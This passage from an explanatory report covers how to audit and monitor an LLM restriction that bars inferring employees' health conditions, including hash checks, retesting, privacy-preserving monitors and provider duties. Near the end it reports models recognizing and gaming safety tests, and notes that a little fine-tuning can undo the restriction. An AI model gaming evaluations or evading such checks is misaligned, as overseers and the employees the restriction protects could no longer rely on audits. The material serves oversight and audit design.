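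These methods identify a model, but a restriction may be only a small part of it. If the provider left out an adapter or shortened the system prompt, the model would still have the same factual knowledge and might pass the identity check. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models with similar designs or training can behave very similarly, and that many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't give. The auditor should combine the identity check with a few hundred new workplace requests, which test the restriction directly.

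The provider can record a hash of the audited weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. If any weight changes, the hash changes too. When the weights are published, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the recorded one. When the model is hosted, the auditor also needs evidence that the server loaded the audited file, and must either trust the provider's records or inspect its systems.

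### Retesting after updates

An audit applies to one combination of weights, system prompt, setting signal and tools, and a change to any of them can undo the restriction. For example, an assistant that gains memory of earlier conversations might collect signs of distress over several months. Fine-tuning by a customer can also undo the restriction, even if the training data covers an unrelated subject.

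Repeating the whole audit after each change would be slow, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change. A reworded system prompt might need only a few hundred test requests in each setting, including the kinds that failed before. A new model, or new training on refusals, needs the full audit with new templates. The provider should keep some templates out of its training data and replace them over time.

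Checking the restriction on a regular schedule is useful even when no update has been announced. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this, but a customer might never hear about those changes either.

### Monitoring without reading everyone's messages

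Tests before release will miss some failures, so somebody has to watch for them in use. The obvious way is to have another model read every conversation and flag violations, but this can expose the people whom the restriction protects. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations contain a violation, and that the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
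|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 900 | 100 |
| **No violation** | 9,990 | 989,010 |

More than nine in ten flagged conversations would contain no violation. A reviewer who checked every flag would read nearly 11,000 private conversations to find 900 violations, and many of those conversations would concern illness or distress, because those topics set off the monitor.

A monitor can do much of its work without human readers. Running inside the employer's or provider's system, it can check whether a reply names a condition the employee hasn't stated, block the reply and add one to a count. A reviewer can check a small random sample of flags, at first reading only the reply, with names removed. Nobody should keep a list of flagged employees, because it would amount to a list of people who may be unwell. Williams and colleagues took a similar approach, using only conversations from people who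 had allowed their use and publishing only overall rates.

This kind of monitor can't detect silent use, because no single reply reveals it. The employer can instead run the paired test on the live assistant each month, using invented files so that nobody's information is exposed. The test also checks whether the live model matches the audited one. Employees and job applicants need a way to complain to someone other than their manager.

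### What "effective and verifiable" could require

The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable" measures where feasible, but doesn't say which measures would qualify. It interprets the workplace ban as not covering written text, so the following would be good practice for a text assistant, and a buyer could require it in the contract.

A provider that serves its model through an interface controls the weights, the updates and usually how the setting signal reaches the model. It could reasonably publish specific claims with their bounds, such as "fewer than 0.55% of short workplace requests in English lead to a violation, with 95% confidence". It could also give independent auditors accounts under both signals, label each version, announce changes before they take effect, and record the version and setting signal for each request without keeping the text. Sending the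 test requests costs little, since the 200 requests in an *API-TAIL* audit cost less than 16 cents, but writing good templates and grading the replies costs much more.

A provider with clinical customers shouldn't have to prove that the capability is absent, because those customers need it. But if it claims that certain parameters stay off in workplaces, it should let an auditor inspect the routing software as well as the logs. It should also investigate complaints about individual employers, as the European Commission expects, without monitoring every employer.

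Once a provider releases a model's weights, it can't see how an employer uses the model, control the setting signal or withdraw a faulty version from computers that already have it. The provider also can't rely on the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems, which, as the Commission notes, doesn't cover systems that fall under the Act's bans. But the restriction is much easier to verify when the weights are public, since anyone can run probes and relearning tests on them and confirm which version they have.

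Testers also have to allow for these models recognizing when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models, many of which have publicly released weights, had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

For released weights, "effective" could mean that the model follows the workplace rule when an employer uses it as supplied, and that the licence and instructions exclude the banned use. An employer that deliberately removes the restriction would then be bypassing a safeguard, which the Commission expects deployers not to do. The provider should also publish how much fine-tuning brings the inference back. If 30 labelled messages are enough, the restriction protects employees from accidental inferences but not from an employer that wants them. To prevent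 deliberate use as well, a provider could offer the clinical version only through an interface and release weights without the capability, if it can show that these weights relearn it no faster than a model that never had it.
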